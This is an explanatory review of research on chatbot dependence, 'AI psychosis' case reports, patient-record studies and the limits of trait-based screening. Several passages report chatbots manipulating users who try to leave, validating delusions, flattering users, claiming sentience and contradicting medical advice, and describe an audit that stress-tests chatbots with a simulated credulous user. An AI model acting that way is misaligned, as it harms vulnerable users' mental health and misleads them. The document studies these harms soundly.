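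People's habits of answering can also create a correlation between two questionnaires. If a tendency to agree with statements correlates at 0.45 with scores on each questionnaire, it would produce a correlation of about 0.2 between them (0.45 × 0.45), even if the traits they measure were unrelated. That is as large as the link Liu and colleagues found between loneliness and dependence. Their loneliness scale included three reverse-scored statements, which should reduce this problem, but their dependence scale had none.

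More elaborate statistics can't establish which came first if all the answers come from the same day. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Loneliness and problematic use of conversational artificial intelligence among college students*, surveyed 400 undergraduates and tested a chain from loneliness to social anxiety, then to self-control, and then to problematic use. The researchers chose that order, and the same correlations could fit a chain from problematic use to loneliness.

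Headlines sometimes omit this caution. Petrova (2025) reports Heng and Zhang's survey under the headline *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, which suggests that the anxiety comes first. The article itself explains that data from a single point in time can't show this.

The product may also contribute as much to dependence as the user's traits do. According to an article from Harvard, an audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used what the researcher Julian De Freitas calls "emotional manipulation tactics" when users signalled that they wanted to leave. Some messages made users feel guilty, and others suggested that they weren't free to go. A user of such an app might truthfully report failing to cut down, and a questionnaire would record this as a fact about the user. If anxious people are also more likely to choose these apps,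 some of the apparent effect of anxiety will be due to the apps.

Researchers can partly address these problems by measuring traits before people first use a chatbot, then following them long enough to see who loses control of their use. They would also need to record which product each person uses. Without such data, a high correlation between attachment anxiety and dependence may only identify people who are already having trouble.

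### Relief for lonely users

Many lonely people say that chatbots help them. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika. Ninety per cent reported loneliness and 90 per cent reported moderate to high social support from the chatbot, so at least 80 per cent reported both. Some described companionship and therapeutic relief.

The survey can't show that Replika made the students less lonely, because it had no comparison group and students who found the app useless had probably stopped using it. The respondents' reports of feeling supported are still evidence of a benefit, since feeling supported is good in itself, but a person may feel supported by a chatbot and remain just as lonely.

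Yan reviewed stronger evidence from a quasi-experiment in which people used a social chatbot for a short time. Their loneliness fell, and later their social anxiety did too, although a quasi-experiment gives weaker evidence of cause than a well-controlled randomised trial. Another set of studies also found lower loneliness among people who used AI companions, and suggested that feeling heard helped explain it. Yan warns against assuming either result would last.

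The loneliest people may benefit most from companion chatbots. Liu and colleagues cite a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with better well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. In their own survey, lonelier people said their companion satisfied their needs more (*r* = 0.34). These findings are also correlational, and reverse causation could explain the Japanese result, since people who are coping better may find it easier to enjoy a companion. But in the study of Character.AI users, well-being was worst among heavy users who had little human support.

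Attachment to a companion chatbot may also go with good outcomes. Yan describes a study of long-term users in which those who felt more attached were less lonely and had better well-being and a clearer sense of who they were. A researcher who treated attachment as a symptom would have counted these users as at risk.

Benefit and dependence can also occur in the same person. Liu and colleagues found that the better a companion satisfied people's needs, the higher they scored on dependence. This link could be an early sign of trouble, or it could mean that people miss things that are good for them. Someone who is housebound might be distressed to lose a companion for a week and still be much better off with it. Researchers would have to ask about the rest of the person's life to tell which explanation is right.

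## Who develops delusions in conversations with chatbots?

During long conversations with a chatbot, some people have become convinced that they have made a breakthrough in physics, that a dead relative is talking to them, or that the chatbot is a god. Journalists call this "AI psychosis". Researchers have found such cases in medical records, and most of those patients had already needed psychiatric treatment. However, tests show that some chatbots encourage delusions much more than others.

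Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. Its symptoms include hallucinations, disorganised thinking and delusions, which the American diagnostic manual defines as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether AI psychosis should be a separate diagnosis. Reported cases mostly involve delusions, often grandiose ones, and rarely hallucinations or disorganised speech, so some clinicians prefer the term "AI-associated delusions". The term "AI psychosis" also implies that AI caused the illness, which nobody has established, and people use it loosely for mania without psychosis, emotional dependence or even ordinary heavy use of chatbots.

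A name may still help, because doctors who know it are more likely to ask patients about chatbots, and researchers need agreed criteria to count cases. But doctors can already use an existing diagnosis and record chatbot use as one of the stresses behind the episode.

Delusions have long drawn on the latest technology. A classic 1919 paper described a delusion about an "influencing machine", with invisible wires running to the patient's bed. Other people have believed they were receiving messages from a radio, which could not reply to them. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* places chatbots in this tradition but accepts that a fluent system that responds to the user is new.

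### Worsening, triggering or merely featuring

A chatbot might worsen an existing illness, trigger a first episode in someone predisposed to one, or become the subject of a delusion that would have arisen anyway.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who was already ill. He believed online media were sending him coded messages about a "mission", and doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic. Six weeks later he had improved only a little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have kept his delusions going, or he may have turned to it because he was still ill.

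*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented first episode of psychosis, in a 26-year-old medical professional it calls Ms. A. She had never had psychosis or mania, but she was taking an antidepressant for depression and anxiety and a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot warned that it could not replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and, as her conviction grew, that she was not crazy. She was in a psychiatric hospital several hours later.

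Pierre and colleagues concluded from her chat logs that the chatbot had helped to form the delusion. But she relapsed three months later, after her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and she had again slept poorly. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the delusion returned largely without the chatbot's encouragement. So that encouragement was probably not necessary for the relapse, though a delusion may return more easily than it first forms.

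In other cases, it is just as hard to separate the chatbot's effect from other possible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot that had suggested she had supernatural powers. By the time her parents took her to hospital, she had also had a week of total insomnia, cold symptoms and fluctuating confusion, and had a slight fever. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose mania followed substance use. A chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

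It is hardest to show that a delusion would have arisen anyway, because nobody can observe what the patient would have believed without the chatbot. Clinicians can record that the delusion is about AI, but they can't tell from this whether the conversations produced it.

### What a collection of cases can't tell us

Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions by design?*, reviewed about 15 cases from the media and published case reports. The recurring themes were spiritual revelation, a sentient or godlike AI, and romance with an AI. Use often began with practical tasks and grew into a fixation. They concluded that chatbots seemed to reinforce delusions rather than cause schizophrenia in people who would not otherwise have had it. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, report that a later version of the review covers 20 media-reported cases. They also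 cite a news report of a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who had spent more than 300 hours talking to a chatbot.

Such collections can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively without coming to harm. Twenty cases would be alarming among a thousand such people but not among ten million. Journalists and doctors are also more likely to write about dramatic cases, and news reports can miss earlier illness that a careful psychiatric history would find.

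Case collections can't identify risk factors either. Suppose 15 of 20 patients had been sleeping badly. This would suggest that sleep loss raises the risk only if bad sleep was less common among similar users without delusions. Even then, the sleep loss might have been an early symptom of mania rather than a cause of it. Likewise, a person may talk to a chatbot for 300 hours because they are already becoming ill.

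### Patient records in Denmark and Tennessee

In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His team later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of the patients, or about 0.07 per cent, most commonly through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Some other patients appeared to benefit, for instance by using chatbots to understand their symptoms.

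Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. Chatbot use had worsened the psychosis in 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent of all the patients searched. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

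| | Chatbot worsened psychosis (28) | Delusion about AI, no recorded chatbot use (28) | Ordinary chatbot use (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| Men | 19 | 14 | 15 |
| First psychotic episode | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 | 22 | 14 |
| Earlier psychiatric medication | 25 | 24 | 16 |
| Schizophrenia | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Bipolar disorder with psychotic features | 7 | 3 | 3 |
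| Substance-induced psychosis | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The middle column is the best evidence that people can develop delusions about AI without talking to a chatbot, although some of these patients may have used chatbots without their doctors recording it.

In the first group, 61 per cent were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 18 per cent of those who used chatbots for ordinary purposes. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. But doctors may ask more questions about possible causes when a patient first becomes psychotic, and so record more chatbot use. The comparison group also had only 17 patients, so the true difference could be much smaller.

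A first psychotic episode also doesn't mean that someone was previously well. Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before. Since 17 were having a first episode and 16 had already been in a psychiatric hospital, at least five must have been hospitalized earlier for something other than psychosis. The researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 patients, become the focus of the delusion in six, and brought on new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. They placed the remaining patient in none of these categories. These judgments are rough, as the raters disagreed about one case in six.

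The Danish rate is about five times the Tennessee rate, but the two are not comparable because the Danish team counted several kinds of harm, while Bergson and colleagues counted only psychosis. Both teams could find only what clinicians had written down. Østergaard thinks the Danish cases are "the tip of the iceberg", and he is probably right that doctors miss many. Doctors may also blame a chatbot too readily after reading about AI psychosis in the news, and Østergaard attributes part of the increase in such notes to greater awareness among staff.

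### OpenAI's weekly estimates

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Out of a reported 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. It also reported that some users showed signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026), the estimates come from OpenAI's own automated classifiers, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

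The estimates describe how many people show signs of illness while using ChatGPT, not how many it has made ill. People with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder use chatbots, so we would expect some signs of psychosis even if ChatGPT never harmed anyone. A classifier may also mistake a novelist's draft for a delusion. Because these signs are so rare, a few such mistakes per 10,000 users could account for most of the total. But the classifier will also miss people who never mention their delusions to ChatGPT.

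Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013 per cent "converges" with OpenAI's figures, which included an estimate that 0.01 per cent of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. This agreement means little because their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users and messages in a single week.

### Are some users more prone to delusions?

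Some people without a psychotic illness have unusual beliefs or experiences that resemble mild psychotic symptoms, a trait psychologists call schizotypy. Ms. A described a longstanding tendency towards "magical thinking", and Pierre and colleagues list schizotypy among the factors that news reports might overlook.

Some traits associated with psychosis may make people more prone to delusions in conversations with chatbots. Augustin and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to reach conclusions on little evidence and to attribute too many intentions to others. Morrin and colleagues suggest that being too quick to detect agents could make people with psychosis especially susceptible to a humanlike chatbot. This fits the laboratory finding that more paranoid people more often see one disc chasing another when it isn't. But Augustin and colleagues caution that healthy people who develop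 delusions with chatbots may have different weaknesses, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Research on social media offers a partial parallel. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a study by Adam Enders and others in which people who used social media more believed more conspiracy theories, but only if they were already inclined to see conspiracies behind events. A chatbot might similarly strengthen odd beliefs mainly in people already prone to such beliefs.

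None of this measures the link in chatbot users. The Danish and Tennessee records contain diagnoses but no scores for schizotypy or paranoia from before patients used a chatbot. Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 articles, found only seven about AI psychosis, and describe that research as heavily conceptual. A direct test would need to measure these traits in a large group of people, record their chatbot use, including which chatbot they used, and follow them to see whose unusual beliefs become stronger.

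### The same user with different chatbots

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, kept the user the same and varied the chatbot. They told a language model, Kimi K2, to play a trusting "seeker" who might be led into delusional thinking but should not start it. It opened each conversation with one of 14 messages, such as a claim that elevators kept stopping at the right floor, then continued for 20 turns. The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 through both the chat website and the API, the connection that software developers use, for a total of 56 conversations.

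Research assistants marked each time the chatbot treated a delusional premise as true or introduced pseudoscience, rated how strongly it did so from 1 to 3, and added up the ratings for each turn. On the website, ChatGPT-4o averaged 3.57 per turn and ChatGPT-5 averaged 1.06. The difference is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. ChatGPT-5 was still far from safe, since it flattered the user nearly once per turn.

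The same version of ChatGPT also behaved differently depending on when and how people used it. ChatGPT-4o's average score for reinforcing delusions was 6.59 through the API, nearly twice its average on the website. When Samuel Paech, one of the audit's co-authors, tested ChatGPT-5 through the API in August 2025 for his own benchmark, its harmful behaviour outweighed its helpful behaviour about tenfold. By October, its helpful behaviour outweighed its harmful behaviour. Readers of a medical note that a patient "used ChatGPT" therefore can't infer much about what the chatbot told the patient.

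The scores are rough, because the two assistants' ratings of delusion reinforcement correlated at only 0.37 and those who pasted messages into the website knew which version they were grading. But automated grading by GPT-5 gave the same main results. Both versions are now old, and real conversations can last far longer than 20 turns. Most importantly, Kimi K2 was instructed to let itself be led, so the audit measured how much the chatbots encouraged delusions, not how many people would have accepted them.

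A user's predisposition and the choice of chatbot can both have large effects on the risk of delusions, so evidence that chatbots differ doesn't show that predisposition is unimportant. The real numbers are unknown, but suppose that in a year a reinforcing chatbot leads to delusions in 300 of every 100,000 predisposed users and 3 of every 100,000 others, while a more careful one leads to delusions in 100 and 1 of every 100,000, respectively. Predisposed users are then 100 times as likely as others to develop delusions with either chatbot, and switching everyone from the reinforcing chatbot to the careful one prevents two-thirds of cases in both groups.

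Chat logs from real users show what reinforcement can look like, though they can't be used to separate the two effects. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. A language model labelled 15.5 per cent of the users' messages as showing signs of delusional thinking, and 21.2 per cent of the chatbots' messages as claiming or implying that the chatbot was sentient. Conversations tended to continue for longer after such claims, perhaps because the claims kept people talking or because the most absorbed users prompted them.

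### Believing in a chatbot's mind without being deluded

All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient. The researchers had excluded logs without signs of delusion and counted treating a chatbot as sentient as one of those signs, so their selection partly accounts for this result. They also had no comparison group of healthy users, many of whom might have said similar things. The result is therefore weak evidence that believing in a chatbot's mind is an early sign of delusion.

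Au Yeung and colleagues cite a YouGov poll from July 2026 in which roughly 10 to 20 per cent of US adults believed that AI systems were already conscious. Even if everyone whom OpenAI flagged for possible psychosis or mania shared this belief, they would make up less than 1 per cent of believers, using the lower figure of 10 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the poll covers US adults and OpenAI's figure covers ChatGPT users in a single week. Still, it suggests that very few believers are psychotic at any one time.

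Experts don't agree either. Most see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious, but Peters notes that others consider the evidence inconclusive. People who think a chatbot is conscious may therefore be mistaken, as may people who are sure it isn't. A delusion, by contrast, is a fixed belief, and under the international diagnostic manual it must also not be normal in the person's culture. One of Moore and colleagues' users believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that he or she must kill its employees. A doctor would have reason to worry about the belief about genocide and the plan to act on it whether or not AI is sentient.

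People can also have delusions involving a chatbot without believing that it has a mind. Nine of the 19 logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel. A person could trust a chatbot's praise for such a theory while considering the chatbot just a very clever calculator. Ms. A, who had experience with language models and understood how they worked, had the delusion that she could talk to her brother through the chatbot.

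## Could a trait score pick out the people who need protection?

A company worried about emotional dependence could ask every new user a few questions about attachment anxiety, or have software estimate the trait from their chats, and then treat high scorers more cautiously. In surveys, more anxiously attached people report more dependence on average, but even a real difference between averages can be nearly useless for deciding about one person, especially when the harm is rare.

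### One million users

Three measures describe how well a test picks people out:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the problem whom the test flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the problem whom the test leaves alone.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV)** is the share of flagged people who have the problem.

Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". PPV also depends on the base rate, which is how common the problem is among the people tested:

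PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a questionnaire has a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and a million people take it.

| | Base rate 0.15% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the problem | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,050 | 35,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 99,850 | 95,000 |
| All flagged | 100,900 | 130,000 |
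| PPV | 1% | 27% |

The questionnaire is equally good in both columns, but with the lower base rate, about 99 in 100 of the people it flags don't have the problem. Specificity would have to be about 99.9 per cent for half of the people flagged to have it.

The lower base rate is realistic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that this share of weekly users shows potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A footnote makes the general point that even a very accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

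Suicide research shows the same effect with real data. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies of algorithms that predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Specificity was high, at 91 to 95 per cent, and sensitivity ranged from 45 to 82 per cent. They then calculated the PPV of a hypothetical algorithm that was ten times as likely to flag people who went on to harm themselves as people who didn't. It would be 0.1 per cent for suicide within a year in the general population, 17 per cent for suicide among people leaving hospital after self-harm, and 66 per cent for repeated self-harm in that same group. They concluded that such algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

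### The people below the cut-off

Dependence and over-trust come in degrees, so treating risk as a scale may be more realistic. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.3 with the risk of harm, both follow a bell curve, and a company flags the highest-scoring 10% of its million users.

About 12 per cent of the flagged users, or 12,000 people, would be among the 5 per cent at highest risk. That is well over twice the 5,000 we would expect from flagging people at random, so the correlation is informative. But the other 88,000 flagged users would not be in the high-risk group, and the company would miss about 38,000 of the 50,000 people who are, or three quarters.

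A user below the trait score's cut-off has about a 4 per cent chance of being in the high-risk group, compared with 12 per cent for a user above it. But there are nine times as many users below the cut-off, so the score misses most of the high-risk group.

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed of heart disease that a large number of people at modest risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. This leads to what he called the prevention paradox, in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. Suppose everyone in the high-risk group will come to harm unless somebody intervenes. A safeguard that prevents a third of the cases among flagged users would help about 4,000 people. A much weaker safeguard that covers everyone but prevents only a tenth of cases would help 5,000, even though 95 per cent of the people it covered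 were never going to be harmed. Spittal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about patients treated in hospital for self-harm, and recommend assessing every patient's needs.

Whether a trait score could pick out these people depends on how concentrated the risk is. In the invented example about delusions, predisposed users were 100 times as likely as others to develop them. If those users made up 1 per cent of the total, they would account for about half of all cases, so reaching them would matter a great deal. Even so, only 3 in 1,000 of them would develop delusions in a year with the worse chatbot. No trait measured so far in chatbot users has shown risk nearly that concentrated.

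### What weakens a real score

A company can't observe a trait directly and has to rely on a score, which contains error. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, gave students seven well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart, to see whether the tasks ranked people in the same order both times. One was the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in, which may differ from the colour the word spells. Almost everybody slows down when the two conflict, and psychologists replicate the effect easily. Yet the size of a student's slowdown had a retest reliability of only 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. Across the tasks, reliability ranged from 0 to 0.82. An impulsivity questionnaire given to the same students had a reliability of 0.70 to 0.91.

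The reliability paradox is that a task can measure individual differences unreliably for the same reason that it works well in experiments. If it affects everyone about equally, people's scores differ little, and even a small random error can hide the differences. Heider and Simmel's film of moving triangles has the same drawback. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* adds that unreliable measures also shrink differences between groups, so a badly measured trait can look less important than it is.

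Even a score with good reliability puts many people on the wrong side of a cut-off. IDAQ scores taken a week apart correlated at 0.84. If scores follow a bell curve, only about six in ten people in the top tenth one week would still be there the next. With a correlation of 0.6, about four in ten would be.

Measurement error also weakens the score's correlation with risk. Suppose the trait itself correlates at 0.3 with risk, but the company measures it with a task whose reliability is 0.4. The correlation between score and risk would fall to 0.19, and about 9 per cent of the flagged users would be in the high-risk group, compared with 5 per cent of users picked at random.

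People also change, and an old score would not show that someone's attachment anxiety had faded since a break-up. A score that works for one group or product may not work for another. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that trained a model on White people's Facebook posts. The model's estimates correlated at 0.39 with White users' depression scores but at only 0.13 with Black users'.

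Many people answer questionnaires carelessly even when nothing depends on their answers. In *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, 60 of 1,287 customers of a gambling site chose "almost always" for all nine questions, which gave them the worst possible score. When the researchers removed people who had answered implausibly fast, the spike at that score disappeared.

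Once a score has consequences, some people will also have a reason to lie. A user who expects to lose access to a beloved companion chatbot for admitting that "I need a lot of reassurance" can easily deny it, and the people most attached to the chatbot would have the strongest motive to do so. No study has yet measured how much this would distort chatbot users' scores, because researchers have so far collected answers in surveys where the answers had no consequences for respondents.

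The dependence questionnaires discussed earlier also have faults, and their developers rarely report how well they pick out individuals. *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (Wei, Chueng and Liu, 2026) describes a promising five-question scale that separates dependence from time spent on chatbots and works similarly for both sexes and across stages of schooling. Wei, Chueng and Liu tested it on 5,855 people and recommend it for screening, but their summary doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity needed to work out how many of the people it flags would be in trouble.

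### Reading traits from chat logs

Inferring a trait from conversations avoids some of these problems, because users don't have to fill anything in and it is harder to disguise a writing style than to tick a different box. But accuracy depends heavily on what people talk about and which trait the software infers.

Personality is hard to infer from ordinary talk. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave three language models transcripts of interviews in which Americans described recent stressful events. The models' estimates of the five main personality traits never correlated above 0.25 with the interviewees' own questionnaire scores. Yet one model gave almost the same estimates when the researchers ran it again on the same transcripts, which shows that estimates can be reliable without being accurate.

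Those models had no special training for the task, but Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, trained models on 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. The models sorted users into three levels of each trait and did better than chance for some combinations of trait and topic. For extraversion, they beat the baseline by 44 per cent when people discussed relationships or reflected on themselves. The best accuracy was about 60 per cent, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. Guessing among three equally common levels would be right 33 per cent of the time.

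A chatbot can infer personality more accurately if it steers the conversation, though this is closer to interviewing users than to silently monitoring them. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot told to draw out relevant information reached an average correlation of about 0.44.

The evidence on attachment anxiety comes from Wang and colleagues' study of young ChatGPT users, which found correlations of about 0.3 between anxiety and word choice. They stress that these are group-level associations, not inferences about individuals. But they still call anxiously attached users a vulnerable group and warn that companies could learn to exploit them. Screening based on a correlation of 0.3 would flag the wrong people most of the time, which would matter to a clinician but might not matter to an advertiser.

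Software seems to infer facts about people's lives and health more easily than their personalities. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) had one language model play 240 users, each with a profile from a US health survey, in conversations with a chatbot. They instructed the model playing the users to keep personal information private by default. Another model then tried to infer 21 facts about each user, such as age, occupation and medication. It could infer only 33 to 41 per cent of each profile, but when it made an inference, its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. Facts about real users may be harder to infer, since a language model playing a user may give hints that another language model can easily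 recognise.

Two 2026 studies tried to detect depression from real conversations, and their results look very different. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, used the ChatGPT histories of 766 people. Tieleman and colleagues used the first week of conversations with Ash, a mental health support chatbot, and tested their model on 422 users. Both compared the software's predictions with a standard questionnaire, counting a score of 10 or more as a case.

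| | ChatGPT histories | Ash conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate in the sample | 25% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 49% | 92% |
| Specificity | About 68% | 64% |
| PPV in the sample | 34% | 91% |
| PPV if the base rate were 5% | About 7% | About 12% |

The 91 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because calling every Ash user depressed would have had a PPV of 80 per cent. The bottom row assumes that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same in a population with less depression. That is doubtful for Ash in particular, because its users came for help and described their symptoms, whereas ChatGPT's users mostly wanted other things.

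Still, the Ash model's scores are informative. If we pick one depressed and one non-depressed user at random, it gives the depressed user the higher score 88 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the best model of ChatGPT histories and 50 per cent by chance. It put only 40 per cent of severely depressed users in the severe category, but it put most of the others in the category just below. It is less useful for following one person over time, because its average error was about 4 points and doctors usually regard a change of 5 as meaningful. Tieleman and colleagues all work for Ash's developer and own shares in it. Sehgal and colleagues judged their own model too weak for screening.

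Accuracy figures can also mislead. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models' judgments of 555 interviews with diagnoses from structured clinical interviews. The best model was right about depression 86 per cent of the time. But only 14.6 per cent of the interviewees were depressed, so answering "no" every time would have been right 85 per cent of the time. The models also tended to overlook anxiety and post-traumatic stress in people who mentioned coping well or having support, even when the models' explanations listed the symptoms. A lonely user who is good at appearing to cope might be missed for the same reason.

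All five models were more accurate about depression in men than in women. The best scored 91 per cent for men and 82 per cent for women. Part of this gap may come from different base rates, since a model that calls someone healthy is more likely to be right in a group with less depression. Differences by race depended on the model and the disorder. For anxiety, GPT-5 Mini correctly classified 69 per cent of White and 56 per cent of non-White interviewees, while GPT-4.1 Mini scored 71 per cent for both.

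*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) removes the problem of base rates by changing only the patient's stated gender, age or ethnicity in written cases. Models chose the right level of urgency about 8 per cent more accurately when the patient was a man, and similar gaps appeared in other tasks. The gaps followed no consistent pattern across models, so a company could not assume that a new model has the same bias as last year's. In some groups, a screening tool with such gaps would miss more of the people in trouble or bother more of the people who are fine.

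### What people are doing now

A trait is at best a distant cause of harm. If Marta tells her chatbot that she has stopped sleeping because she can't stop talking to it, her attachment anxiety hardly matters. The chatbot can respond to the problem she has now without anyone classifying her by personality.

Late-night use is a less informative sign. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, users with more depressive symptoms had 14.2 per cent of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7 per cent for the others. If these shares follow bell curves, a randomly chosen user from the first group would have a larger share of late-night chats than one from the second only about 60 per cent of the time. Sehgal and colleagues note that people may be up late because of shift work or caring for someone. Someone who chats through a single night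 may be in crisis or working to a deadline.

Heavy use is also a poor sign of who needs protection. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults' own accounts of being dependent on AI did not match time-based measures. The rating instructions in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, state that "Extensive use does not equal dependency" and treat direct statements of dependence as strong evidence.

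Direct statements are more useful because few people make them without a reason. Suppose that in a given week 40 per cent of users in serious trouble tell the chatbot so, and that software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users because of something they say. At a base rate of 0.15 per cent, a million users would produce 600 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, for a PPV of 38 per cent. This hypothetical signal would miss the 900 users in trouble who say nothing, so it would find fewer cases than the questionnaire, which found 1,050, but it would wrongly flag about 99 per cent fewer people.

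Online gambling offers a partial test, because operators have detailed records of what customers do. *The Development of Empirically Derived Australian Low-Risk Gambling Limits* checked how well limits on spending and frequency identify people who report harm from gambling. Among gamblers in Tasmania, 3.7 per cent reported harm. The rate was 21 per cent among those whose yearly spending exceeded a strict version of the limit, nearly six times the base rate, but about four in five of them reported no harm. With a version of the limit designed to miss fewer people who report harm, only 7 per cent of those over the limit reported it.

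A questionnaire would do about as well. The short gambling-harm screen tested in *Opportunity Costs or Not?* had a sensitivity of 88 per cent and a specificity of 84 per cent. At a base rate of 3.7 per cent, its PPV would be about 17 per cent, though the comparison is rough because that study counted milder problems as cases. Behavioural data therefore aren't automatically more accurate than self-report, even where losing money is a large part of the harm. The accuracy of behavioural detectors is also hard to judge. *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, a review, notes that researchers check them against indirect standards, such as lists of excluded players or the players' own questionnaires.

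Chatbot companies already use signals from conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT looks for signs of suicide, self-harm or violence that build up over one or several conversations. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious safety concern arises. In OpenAI's tests, which used difficult simulated cases, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50 per cent. The announcement gives no rate of false alarms among real users.

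Software can also monitor the chatbot's side of the conversation. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed the messages of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had encouraged for nearly a month to believe that the fate of the world depended on him. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to him. A company could act on such flags without judging whether the user was predisposed to delusions, because telling any user such things is a fault in the product.

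### A cheap offer of help

A PPV of 1 per cent might be good enough if the company only offers help. Doctors accept many false alarms from screening when the next step is a minor burden. If flagged users see only a friendly line about where to find support, 1,050 of them may get something they need, while the other 99,850 lose a second reading it.

This argument is reasonable, and we can calculate when it holds. In the first example, about 95 users are wrongly flagged for each one correctly flagged. Offering help to all flagged users is therefore worthwhile if it benefits a person with the problem more than about 95 times as much as it harms a person without it. Showing them a single line of text might well meet that condition.

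But if the offer is that harmless, the company could make it to everyone. The questionnaire missed 450 people with the problem among the 899,100 users it didn't flag, or about one in 2,000. If the benefit to someone with the problem is more than 2,000 times the burden of making one offer, everyone should get the offer and the score is unnecessary. If the benefit is less than 95 times the burden, nobody should get it. The score is useful only between those limits, for help that imposes a small burden, such as a message that interrupts the conversation or a call from one of a limited number of counsellors.

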